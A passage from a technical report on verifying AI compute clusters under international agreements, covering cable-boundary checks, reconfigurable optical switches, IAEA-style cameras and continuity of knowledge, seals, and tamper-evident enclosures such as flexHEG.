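| Eight-GPU servers, standing alone | 576 | 1,152 | 0 | 0 |
| 72-GPU racks, fixed size | 1,152 | 2,304 | 0 | 1,792 |
| 72-GPU racks, expandable but standing alone | 1,152 | 2,304 | 0 | 2,944 |
| 72-GPU racks, joined to other units | 1,152 | 2,304 | 1,152 | 1,792 |

When a unit is joined to others at full speed, 1,152 compute cables cross its boundary, so checking only the boundary saves much less work. Drawing the boundary around the whole group of joined units would make more sense. Neither kind of check can rely on a random sample, since a single bad link may be enough for a violation.

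A boundary check doesn't show how the servers inside are connected or which chips they contain. In the earlier example of 16 servers in two groups, inspectors who drew one boundary around all 16 would find the fiber to the building next door, but not the cables joining the two groups. To find those, they would need a boundary around each group. They would still have to count and identify the chips.

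The Verifier hardly needs to know the internal wiring to enforce a cap on training runs, because the upper limit given earlier for a run already assumes that all the joined chips work at full speed. Poor internal wiring can only lower the real figure. A full check of the wiring becomes worthwhile when the Prover wants credit for an internal restriction, for example by claiming that 128 GPUs in one room are two separate machines of 64.

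### Why wiring is not topology

Devices cabled through a switch can exchange data only if the switch's settings allow it. In a SuperPOD, different kinds of traffic share Ethernet switches, and anyone who controls the settings on those switches can change which machines reach each other while every cable still matches the plan.

An ordinary switch reads each packet of data and forwards it, whereas an optical circuit switch turns tiny mirrors so that light from one fiber enters another, much as if a technician had joined the two. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google supercomputer that depends on optical circuit switches whose mirrors move in milliseconds. It has 4,096 chips in 64 blocks of 64, with fixed electrical links inside each block. Each block also has 96 optical links to a set of 48 optical circuit switches, two to each switch.

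Inspectors who traced all 6,144 optical links in this machine and found every one correct still wouldn't know whether it was configured as a single computer of 4,096 chips or as 64 separate computers with no path between them, because the same cables allow both. Each of the 48 switches takes two cables from each block, from opposite faces. If a switch can join any of the 64 cables from one side to any of the 64 from the other, it has 64 factorial ways to connect them all, or about 10^89. In notes on the system, Lockwood reports that the job-scheduling software also triggers changes to the switch settings, and that rearranging the network takes ten seconds.

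Google still builds its large clusters this way. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (Green, Yuki and Thottethodi, 2026) describes fixed wiring inside the blocks and reconfigurable links between them in several generations of these clusters, including the latest. The paper also presents new topologies that would work on Google's existing cabling. In simulations where every chip sent data to every other, the new topologies were on average 1.6 times as fast as the best of Google's standard layouts. A cable map is therefore not enough to determine how fast a cluster is, let alone how its owner has divided it.

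Jouppi and colleagues say an air gap separates different customers' parts of the machine. This is a fair description from a customer's point of view, since no light passes between the parts. A Verifier can't rely on the gap in the same way, because the Prover controls the mirrors and can use them to connect the parts almost immediately.

A correct cable map can rule out connections between machines. If no chain of cables leads from one machine to another, no switch setting can connect them by cable. Where a chain exists, the Verifier must either assume that the machines are connected or obtain evidence about the settings. Assuming that they are connected is simple but hard on honest owners. On one day in November 2022, 29 percent of the jobs on Google's machines used fewer than 64 chips, and only 8 percent used 2,048 or more. A Verifier who relied only on the cables would treat every one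 of those jobs as running on a computer of 4,096 chips.

### Links that inspectors miss or cannot reach

A wiring check covers only the cables that inspectors found, as they were on the day of the visit. Ansari considers physical inspection ready for use now, but points out that it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors can overlook a fiber even during a visit, because it is thin and may lie under a floor or in a bundle with hundreds of others. Missing one cable can matter a lot, because a cable with eight fibers carries 800 gigabits per second, four times the minimum uplink that NVIDIA recommended for the earlier SuperPOD. Corning gives a reach of up to 500 meters for single-mode fiber, the long-distance type, which is enough to reach another building on many sites. Multimode fiber reaches only 50 meters. The two types normally have different colors, so a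 yellow single-mode cable is worth checking if the plan shows aqua multimode there. But color is only a convention, and it doesn't show where a cable goes.

Some links run inside equipment, where nobody can trace them without taking it apart. In a 72-GPU rack, each GPU has a link to each of 18 switch chips, according to the version of NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for that design, which makes 1,296 links in the rack's copper cartridges. The layout that Jouppi and colleagues describe for Google's TPU v4 implies that 64 of the 144 internal links in a block are on circuit boards.

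In practice, inspectors should treat a rack or block as a single point in the graph and assume that all the chips in it can exchange data freely. They then need to check only the connections that leave it. These checks should cover any fast links of the type that normally stays inside, since NVIDIA allows up to 576 GPUs, or eight racks' worth, to share one network of such links.

### Cabling designed for inspection

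Owners can make these checks much easier when they build a cluster, starting with separate cables and switches for each network. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya's research note on devices that copy network traffic, argues that physical separation leaves fewer paths to cover. Separation also lets a Verifier rely on where a wire runs, which is stronger evidence than the address information in the traffic. The SuperPOD's compute network is already separate, so inspectors who find no compute cable leaving the room have ruled out the fastest way of joining the SuperPOD to another cluster. But each server is also on the Ethernet network, so data can still leave through the uplink at whatever speed the uplink allows.

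Visible cable routes also help inspectors. According to AMD, raised floors hide power and network cables, while buildings on a concrete slab carry them in overhead trays. AMD lists visual clutter as a drawback of the trays, but for an inspector, clutter is much better than hidden cables. Slabs are standard in new AI data centers because the racks are heavy and need liquid cooling, so inspectors should have more trouble in older buildings.

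Outside links should leave through as few places as possible. nacicankaya notes that only a few fiber uplinks leave a typical facility, even when the network beyond it is complicated. Guo and Tomlinson's architecture has an access zone for connections to outside networks, but its storage systems also exchange data with external storage systems. If the owner sends both kinds of traffic through one exit, inspectors have only one opening to watch.

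The owner can also leave out ports that it doesn't need. In the 16-rack unit, choosing the fixed-size version over the expandable one removes 1,152 empty ports. The cluster then can't grow later, which many companies would find hard to accept, though an owner asking for lighter treatment as a small cluster might not mind.

It is harder to persuade an owner to give up optical circuit switches. *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022) contrasts them with fixed cabling, which people have to change by hand. Fixed cabling suits a Verifier better, because the direct links between machines stay as inspectors found them until someone moves a cable. But Google has good reasons to use optical switches. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that without them, the computers that control the chips would have to be available 99.9 percent of the time for the machine to be reasonably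 productive. With them, 99.0 percent is enough for most job sizes, because the network can route around failures. A compromise would be to allow optical switches inside the boundary but not across it. The owner could then rearrange the cluster without affecting the result of a boundary check.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that verification has to adapt to the many different chips and network layouts that developers use. Standard designs would reduce this problem. *Jellyfish* points out that the software for detecting miswired cables has to be written only once for a standard layout. The same is probably true of an inspector's checklist.

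The best time to inspect cable routes is during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing design information verification from the IAEA, so that inspectors can check that a data center has no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters. On the same visits, the inspectors could also photograph the cable ducts before builders close the walls and floors.

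## Cameras, guards and the record between inspections

Inspectors who have counted the chips and traced the cables know a cluster's configuration on the day of their visit. To rely on that result a month later, the Verifier needs an unbroken record showing that nothing has changed. Nuclear inspectors call such a record continuity of knowledge. Georgia Tech describes it as a chain of verification over time that ends when someone removes a camera or breaks a seal.

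Of the four claims, this kind of record mainly supports constancy. It carries forward whatever the last inspection found, including any mistakes. If inspectors in March overlooked a fiber running to the next building, even perfect footage from March to June would not reveal it.

The IAEA relies on continuity of knowledge because its inspectors are rarely on site. In 2023, according to the IAEA, it had 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards, and its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field carrying out 3,136 verifications. That is an average of about 2.3 visits and ten days of fieldwork per location. For much of the rest of the year, the agency depended on seals and 1,376 surveillance cameras, and it received data remotely from 165 facilities. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) reports more than 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 locations.

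### How a safeguards camera works

The camera's housing shows signs of any attempt to open it. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, a protected core inside the housing holds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic keys, and has its own active tamper detection. Batteries keep the camera running for extended periods without outside power, so it can continue recording during a power cut.

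The camera takes still pictures at fixed intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more. Stills use less battery power than video and are easier to analyze. Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the images, and authentication lets the agency check that each one came from that camera and that nobody has altered it. In a typical scheme, the camera uses a secret key to compute a code from the image, and if even one pixel changes, the code no longer matches the image.

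Reviewers can use other sensors to find the images that matter. At reactors, inspectors compare the pictures with readings from radiation detectors to see what caused a change in the radiation level. A newer device, the laser curtain, detects anyone or anything entering a defined area. The IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four countries by the end of 2024, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

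The images either go to the IAEA over a secure connection or stay at the site until an inspector collects them. Remote transmission reduces visits and lets the agency notice early when a camera is failing. Software picks out the images that contain movement, and inspectors judge whether the movement fits what the operator declared. The IAEA has begun to use deep learning for this review and has authorized it at seven facilities in Canada, where it reports substantially shorter review times. Canada's reactors need new fuel several times a day, so they are a fairly close nuclear parallel to a busy data hall.

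The same report puts the availability of the agency's cameras, electronic seals and other field systems above 99.9 percent and attributes this to spare equipment and preventive maintenance. The figure is the share of system uses without a failure, so it doesn't show how long a typical gap in the record lasts.

### The gap in Iran

Inspectors can lose the record between visits, as they did in Iran. In February 2021 Iran cut back the International Atomic Energy Agency's access. The cameras in Iran's centrifuge workshops kept running for a time, but Iran held the recordings and was to release them only if the parties revived the 2015 nuclear deal, which they never did. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

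The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that made parts for Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. As a result, it cannot give any information on how many centrifuges Iran now has. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reports that the agency put cameras back under a deal with Iran. New cameras can't show what a workshop produced while it was unmonitored.

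A second, larger gap opened in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Just before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, fairly close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of the 60 percent material. A year later the agency could not report the size, composition or whereabouts of any of the stockpile. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

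The agency's earlier measurements were still accurate, but they were no longer evidence about the present. The break in the record had several causes, including a war, so a gap is not by itself proof of cheating.

Inspectors can partly recover from a gap in the record by repeating the inspection. In a data hall, they could recount the chips and recheck the cables to establish which chips are there now and how they are linked, but this would not show what the owner had connected and run during the gap.

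How long a gap the Verifier can tolerate depends on how quickly someone could commit a serious violation. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect diversion within one month, a deadline it had already missed in Iran by the end of July 2025, according to the IAEA (2026). A similar deadline for AI clusters follows from the upper limit on a training run given earlier:

longest tolerable gap = operations in a forbidden run / (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

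If the forbidden run is 10^26 operations and each GPU performs 10^16 operations per second, a site with 9,216 GPUs would need 12.6 days and one with 100,000 would need 28 hours. Real clusters run below their rated speed, so the run would take somewhat longer, but at the largest sites it would still take days rather than months. If such a site is supposed to consist of many small, separate clusters, its cameras therefore need spares, and the Verifier needs to hear about a camera failure almost at once.

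### Cameras in a data hall

A camera above an aisle can record who came in, which rack they opened and whether they left with a server tray. Scher and Thiergart give cameras the narrow role of helping ensure that declared chips don't leave the data center after inspectors have counted them. The chips present at the last count, plus those carried in, minus those carried out, should equal the chips present at the next count. Data halls have few doors, so a handful of cameras can cover all the chips moving in or out.

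The Verifier has to choose the interval between pictures to suit the fastest action it needs to catch. Gabor Hadfi, who headed the IAEA's surveillance team, explained that long intervals are acceptable in nuclear storage because moving the material requires a crane. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes is certain to catch a 20-minute server replacement, but has only about a 3 percent chance of catching a 20-second cable change. Cameras that watch cables therefore need to take a picture every few seconds, or start when a sensor detects someone in the aisle.

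A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 1,390 racks if each rack holds 72. If one camera covered ten racks, the site would need 139 cameras, a tenth as many as the IAEA has worldwide. At one picture per second, they would take 12 million pictures a day, nearly all of them showing empty aisles.

Even complete footage misses much of the configuration, such as whether a cable carries nothing or 800 gigabits per second and which chips are inside a replacement tray. Some changes involve no visible action. Google's optical circuit switches, for example, can rearrange a cluster in seconds without anyone entering the hall. Footage is most useful for helping inspectors choose which racks to open on their next visit. Between visits, devices that monitor the chips could provide measurements, as radiation detectors do in a reactor.

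### Forty repairs a day

Almost any movement in a nuclear store is worth checking because little moves there, but technicians in a large AI cluster open equipment every day for good reasons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained a large language model, reports that a training run on 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Software bugs caused only 54 of those stops. The table scales the stops from other causes up to a full year at a site with 100,000 chips.

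| Cause of the stop | Meta's cluster, 54 days | 100,000 chips, one year | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except software bugs | 365 | about 15,000 | 41 |
| Faulty GPU or GPU memory | 220 | about 9,100 | 25 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | about 1,400 | 4 |

These figures indicate only roughly how often someone would open a rack. They could be too high because a restart clears some faults without a repair, or too low because Meta counted only faults that stopped the run and planned maintenance adds more visits. The GPUs were also H100s, which NVIDIA launched in 2022, and newer models may fail more or less often. Still, the owner of a site this size could legitimately need to open racks something like 15,000 times a year.

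If each opening produces 20 minutes of footage, reviewers have 5,000 hours to watch, which is full-time work for about three people. That is affordable if software has already discarded the footage of empty aisles.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If reviewers wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest repairs, the site would produce 150 false alarms a year, about three a week. If one real violation also occurred that year, and reviewers had a 90 percent chance of flagging it, fewer than one flag in 150 would be genuine. A flag, like an odd meter reading, therefore justifies further investigation but not an accusation.

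A Verifier that treats every flag as cheating will soon wreck the agreement, but one that ignores flags gives a dishonest owner a ready excuse. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sees the same dilemma in all technical checks on AI hardware, and notes that an anomaly doesn't by itself reveal whether a fault or a person caused it. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. In a data hall, the owner might first show the work order for the repair, then the failed part, and then allow an inspection of the rack.

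Inspectors don't have to follow up every repair in person. To alter 1 percent of 100,000 chips, at four chips per tray, someone would have to tamper with 250 trays. If that happened during 250 of the year's 15,000 openings, a random sample of 179 openings would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one where tampering occurred. Sampling fails for cables, as it does in inspections, because the same sample would have only about a 1 percent chance of including a single changed link. Server replacements matter as well as the 1,400 network repairs, because replacing a server usually requires unplugging its network cables. It would make more sense for software to check cables by comparing pictures of every port before and after each repair. This is easier than interpreting what a technician did in between, though it works only for ports that the camera can see.

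### Secrets on film

Footage can expose the same secrets as a visit, and it also shows when new equipment arrives and how often parts fail. The cameras are also a worry because each is a small computer that sits close to valuable secrets and that the other side may have built. Baker points out that states accepted inspectors and their equipment near sensitive information in nuclear agreements. They might do so again, but a company guarding a trained model especially fears electronics it doesn't control.

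The cheapest protection is to restrict what the cameras can see. They can face doors, aisles and the places where cables leave. The two sides would have to agree on each camera's view in advance and check it at every inspection, because a nudged camera may miss an important rack.

Cankaya proposes a way to let less information out of the building when checking records of network traffic. The Prover keeps the records, and the Verifier receives only hash commitments, short fingerprints that fix the data without revealing it. Later the Verifier picks records at random, and the Prover must produce them for examination in a secure environment that discloses only an agreed result. The same method would suit camera footage. Each camera would send out a fingerprint of every picture as it took it. The owner could not later substitute an altered picture, because its fingerprint would not match.

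Combined with sampling, this would expose very little. If the Verifier requested footage of 179 repairs at 20 minutes each, it would see about 60 hours a year from the whole site. Cankaya goes further with sensors that listen for radio or acoustic signals, which would send the Verifier only an alarm. Cameras could work that way too, but the Verifier would then depend heavily on the software that triggers the alarm, and both sides would want to examine it.

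A serious weakness of on-site storage is that the owner can withhold the footage, as Iran did with recordings from its centrifuge workshops. The cameras there recorded as intended, but the agency couldn't use the recordings. Fingerprints prove that footage exists and is unaltered, but they can't make an owner hand it over. An agreement can treat refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest for inspections. That may be enough against a covert adversary, but a Prover who is ready to leave the agreement can keep everything. A Verifier might therefore accept on-site storage for footage of the aisles but insist on receiving pictures of the doors immediately, since they reveal less and are the best evidence of whether chips have left.

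### Guards and access logs

Owners already keep logs of who opens which door. A log kept by the Prover is weak evidence on its own, but the Verifier can compare it with other records. Every entry should match a person on camera, and every visit to a rack should match a work order and a failed part. Even an honest owner will have occasional mismatches, because people hold doors for colleagues and forget paperwork. Trials at cooperative sites would show how many to expect, as they would for cabling mistakes.

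Guards, unlike cameras, can stop a person at the door and look inside a box. Cankaya thinks they may be needed because seals, cameras and hardware fingerprints help, but full assurance against a highly capable state with physical access to the equipment is unlikely in the near future, if ever. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they touch inside.

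The cost depends on the number of posts. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time guards. If each side insists on its own guard, that doubles to about ten. This is a small expense for a site with 100,000 accelerators but a large one for a university with 128, which is another reason to treat small clusters more lightly.

Guards and inspectors are also a risk to the Prover, because someone might recruit them as spies. Cankaya suggests that the Prover could require teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This would also help the Verifier, who worries that the owner might bribe or pressure a guard. Most guards could stay outside the data hall, checking people and equipment at the entrance while cameras cover the aisles.

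## Seals and tamper-evident enclosures

A seal on a rack door needs no attention between visits, unlike guards and cameras, which need it constantly. If inspectors check the seal in March and find it intact in June, they have evidence that nobody opened the door in between. Like footage, a seal mainly supports the claim that the cluster's configuration has not changed.

### Showing, reacting and keeping out

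*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of device that people call "tamper-proof". Opening a tamper-evident enclosure leaves a trace that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect an intrusion as it happens and trigger a reaction, such as erasing secret keys. A tamper-resistant enclosure, such as a bank safe, keeps intruders out or at least makes entry slow and expensive.

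Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that evidence is enough for claims about the past if nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Promises about future use also need a response to tampering. Suppose the owner of the 16-server cluster says in June that its two groups of servers have stayed separate since March. Unbroken seals on the compute switches support that claim. If the owner instead promises to keep the groups separate for five years, seals are not enough, because the owner could cut them the next day, turn the inspectors away and train on all 128 GPUs. Only chips that stop working when someone tampers with them would prevent that.

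Evidence of tampering therefore deters only a covert adversary, and it can come late. A site with 9,216 GPUs might finish a forbidden run in about two weeks, so inspectors who check the seals every three months might not find a broken one until long after the run ended.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that stealing a trained model might take only one compromised device, while breaking a rule on training would take many. Most violations of a declared configuration also need many devices, which favors tamper evidence. The exception is an undeclared link, since a single cable can be enough.

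### Numbers, loops and random patterns

The simplest seal is a numbered strip or wire loop. Inspectors pass it through the handles of a rack door, fasten it and write down the number. Anyone who opens the door has to break the seal, and a replacement would have a different number. This works only if nobody can make a second seal with the same number.

Random markings are harder to copy. Reflective flakes in clear lacquer, for example, settle in a pattern that even the manufacturer would struggle to repeat. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they apply the seal and compare it with a new photograph on the next visit. The IAEA has long used a similar idea in its metal seals, recording unique marks inside each one before use and checking them afterwards.

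Some fiber-loop seals contain many thin strands of plastic fiber, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. Light shone through the loop then produces a pattern of bright and dark points unique to that seal. Electronic versions continuously send light pulses through the loop and log when the pulses stop and restart. The Verifier can compare those times with the owner's repair records, and an electronic seal with an outside connection can raise an alarm immediately.

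In a data hall, seals could go on rack doors, server tray covers and the plugs in empty ports. A locked cage around a 144-port switch would protect every port with one seal. Independent testers have defeated many kinds of seal, and Petrie and Aarne note that these reportedly include some Cold War designs.

An intact seal does not rule out undeclared chips, because they may have been in the rack when inspectors sealed it. Inspectors therefore have to examine the contents immediately before closing the door, with both parties present until the seal is in place.

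A seal also does not affect what passes through the openings the enclosure needs. Data can leave through a permitted cable while the door stays shut, and the owner can change the settings on a sealed switch remotely.

An intact seal on the door may not be the one that inspectors put there. To rule this out, inspectors need their own record of the original seal's pattern and control over the stock of unused seals. Some owners will prefer passive seals because a piece of lacquer or plastic fiber cannot record or transmit anything.

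### Conductive meshes and the FIPS levels

A seal on a door doesn't stop someone from going through the wall. Makers of hardware security modules, small computers that guard cryptographic keys for banks and cloud companies, solve this by wrapping the whole device in a mesh of fine electrical tracks. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes IBM's version. The tracks run back and forth on four layers of flexible plastic under a hard resin, and are at most 0.3 millimeters apart on the most sensitive layer. A circuit inside continuously measures their resistance. A hole will almost certainly break a track, and the circuit then erases the keys.

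The tamper-detection circuit has to run even when the module is off, so it needs a battery from the day it leaves the factory. If the battery dies, the keys are lost and nobody can vouch for the device. One IBM model was specified only for 10 to 35 °C. Heat or vibration in transit can cause false alarms, so suppliers typically ship the modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. An AI chip would be hard to protect this way because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat.

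The main standard for these modules is FIPS 140-3, which the US government sets for cryptographic equipment. It has four levels of security.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts, with no tamper evidence |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases its keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, with erasure of keys, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

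Level 2 corresponds to tamper-evident enclosures, and levels 3 and 4 to tamper-responsive ones. Staat and colleagues give examples certified under the previous version of the standard. A level 3 module from Amazon has a hard metal case and a switch under its removable cover, while a level 4 module from IBM adds a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. The difference between levels 3 and 4 can be small. Immler and colleagues found that HP had certified one module at both levels, with protection against extreme temperatures the only apparent difference.

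Immler and colleagues explain that evaluators certify a device by scoring how much effort a successful attack would take, on the assumption that some attack is always possible. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM model, and it was unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. The four devices protect small modules rather than racks of AI chips.

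### Enclosures that produce a key

Immler and colleagues designed a cover intended to work without the battery. The cover is a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from accidental differences in manufacturing. Chips often contain such functions, but this one uses irregularities in the enclosure itself, so damage to the enclosure damages the key.

The cover is a flexible circuit board, 14 centimeters square in the test version, with a fine mesh of electrodes. Each pair of electrodes can hold a slightly different electrical charge because no two tracks are made exactly alike. At the factory, the device measures 128 of these differences, computes a key from them, encrypts its sensitive data with the key and then discards the key. Each time the device starts up, it measures the cover again and recomputes the key. If someone has drilled through the cover, the measurements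 change, the key is wrong and the data stays encrypted.

The team made 115 covers and drilled into several of them. They calculated that a single hole 0.3 millimeters wide ruins at least 23 of the 128 measurements. Each measurement contributes about 3.46 bits of unpredictability to the key, so the loss is

23 × 3.46 ≈ 80 bits

If nobody repairs the hole, someone guessing the missing part would face 2^80 possibilities, or about 10^24. Trying them all at a billion guesses per second would take 38 million years.

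The measurements also drift a little with noise and temperature, and the device has to correct for this drift or it would lock out its honest owner. More correction makes such lockouts rarer but also lets more damage go undetected.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes two versions of this design, a cover for part of a circuit board and an envelope around the whole board. Staat and colleagues doubt that such covers would scale easily to a complete server. Petrie and Aarne add that computing the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some intrusions while the device is running. To stop those, the enclosure also needs sensors that react within milliseconds.

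### Radio inside the housing

Staat and colleagues propose radio for larger enclosures. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The signal bounces off everything in the case, so the received signal serves as a fingerprint of the contents. The system stores a reference fingerprint when it is set up, compares each new one with it, and raises an alarm when

distance(current fingerprint, reference) > threshold

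Fans, heat and electrical noise also change the fingerprint. A low threshold therefore causes false alarms, while a high one misses intrusions.

To measure this, the team had a robot repeatedly push a needle 1 millimeter thick through holes in the lid of a running server, to a depth of 40 millimeters, for ten days while the server's computing load rose and fell. The team set the threshold so that no normal reading caused an alarm. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost less than $5 each. The needle could have gone in at 170 positions, but these results are for the 117 in the part of the case that the radio covered well. The team concluded that covering the rest would take more antennas.

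The earlier system used a very wide band of radio frequencies, which regulators might not allow. The system in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) works in a band 350 times narrower and adds a small panel whose 64 elements can change how they reflect the signal. The team tested it at 250 positions in a desktop computer, with a needle 0.3 millimeters thick.

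| Test in the narrow band | False alarms | Insertions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, panel tuned to ignore the fan, original threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, panel tuned, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the panel made a large difference, but the false-alarm rates are per reading. The earlier system's laboratory instrument took about 2.5 seconds for each averaged reading, and at that pace a rate of 2.4 percent would mean about 35 false alarms an hour. Both teams chose thresholds that would produce zero false alarms, which makes the zeros less reassuring. Even setting that aside, ten days without a false alarm on one server cannot rule out a rate of one every three or four days. Across the 2,304 trays of a 128-rack SuperPOD, that rate would produce nearly 700 false alarms a day. The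 owner might tolerate a few if an alarm only calls an inspector, but almost any rate is too high if an alarm destroys the chips.

However, a Verifier who checks configurations has an easier task than these tests suggest. Someone guarding a key has to detect even a thin needle, but to change a cluster's configuration, the owner has to replace a chip, add a card or attach a cable. Staat and colleagues found that opening a lid disturbs the signal much more than inserting a needle does. A Verifier could therefore set a higher detection threshold and have fewer false alarms, though nobody seems to have published such a test on a server full of AI chips.

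### How large to make the enclosure

An enclosure can surround anything from one chip to a whole room. The table compares the options for a SuperPOD of 9,216 GPUs, assuming two GPUs per board. The times between faults are based on the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, excluding software bugs.

| Enclosure | GPUs inside | Number at the site | Average time between faults inside | What has to pass through |
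|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 9,216 | 6.6 years | Heat, power and every data connection |
| Board | 2 | 4,608 | 3.3 years | Heat, power and most data connections |
| Tray | 4 | 2,304 | 20 months | Coolant, power, copper links and network cables |
| Rack | 72 | 128 | 34 days | Coolant, power and network cables |
| Pod (scalable unit) | 576 | 16 | 4 days | Coolant, power and cables to other pods |
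| Room | 9,216 | 1 | 6 hours | Coolant, power, uplinks and people |

Cooling is hardest for the smallest enclosures. Petrie and Aarne explain that a barrier between a chip and the metal plate that cools it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the barrier also encloses the plate, coolant pipes must pass through it. They suggest keeping the coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing only its heat through the wall. For air cooling, they suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside. An enclosure around a rack or room doesn't need such delicate measures, because its pipes can enter at a few places that inspectors can examine.

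Larger enclosures also have fewer cable openings for their size. The 5,184 copper cables that join the GPUs in a 72-GPU rack all stay inside a sealed rack, whereas a sealed tray would have 288 of them running through its back wall. A standalone pod may need only a few uplinks. Having fewer openings makes larger enclosures attractive for checking isolation. An inspector can read 128 rack seals in a day.

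Repairs expose less hardware if the enclosures are small. The site has nearly four faults a day whatever the size of its enclosures, but opening a rack to fix one GPU exposes the other 71. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody opens, and suggest building in spare chips so that it can keep working after some have failed. At the fault rate in Meta's run, a rack of 72 GPUs would have about 20 GPU faults in three years. Restarting the machine would clear some of them, but the owner would still need many spares. Spares also work better in some networks than in others. In NVIDIA's racks, every GPU connects to central switches, so the rest can keep working when one fails, but a failure in a grid of Google's TPUs disrupts the routes between the failed chip's neighbors.

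Petrie and Aarne say larger enclosures are quicker to introduce because they need less adapting to each chip model. But an intruder who gets into one can reach more GPUs, and its larger surface has more room for flaws.

Sealed trays inside a watched room look like the best compromise for checking a configuration. A technician could swap a faulty tray for a spare that inspectors had already examined and sealed, without opening either, and both parties could attend the repair later. The tray seals would support the membership claim, and the room would limit the exits. The cables between trays would still need the usual checks.

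### The flexHEG enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) depends on enclosures more than any other proposal. Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would share an enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small open-design computer that checks how the chip is used. The processor would ideally sit on the only path for data into and out of the enclosure, for instance in the network card. It could then encrypt outgoing data and control which other chips can read it, so communication within the cluster would depend on encryption keys as well as cables. The processor would also log the chip's work. None of these functions would be reliable if someone could open the enclosure and alter the processor.

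To enforce promises about future use, the enclosure would need a network of sensors, so that no single failure disables the alarm, and a battery to keep them running. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to disable a chip:

- **A voltage surge.** Capacitors charge up during normal operation and release their charge into the chip. This could be added to existing hardware.
- **Antifuses.** These are tiny switches that close permanently under high voltage. Thousands or millions of them spread through the chip would make it useless, but the manufacturer has to design them in.
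- **A reactive coating.** A small charge on the chip's surface would destroy it with heat. This is the most experimental of the three.

Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This matters to a government that fears a rival might switch off its data centers.

Timing is a weak point of the plan. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centers then planned. They estimated that a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and could be in use within one to three years. If the whole system were built into new chips instead, it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips displaced older ones in leading AI work. They guessed that owners would typically accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent, or 5 percent if regulations required it.

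Progress so far looks modest. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident or trustworthy way of monitoring their use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) still listed tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among proposed solutions.

### How far to rely on the hardware

Petrie and colleagues want to rely on the hardware because they doubt that rival states would trust anyone with the deep access that detailed checks require. A chip in a secure enclosure could check its own use and reveal only the result. It could also restrain actors that punishment doesn't deter, such as terrorist groups or very powerful states, which guards can't do once the host government has expelled them.

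Cankaya takes the opposite view, proposing a system that rival states could install within weeks or months and that uses seals and unclonable functions only to supplement cameras, guards and random inspections. One reason is that a state can rehearse an attack in secret on copies of the equipment and use it only when it works reliably. Another is that nobody can prove that an advanced chip has no hidden flaws. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Inspectors would check any seals on their random visits.

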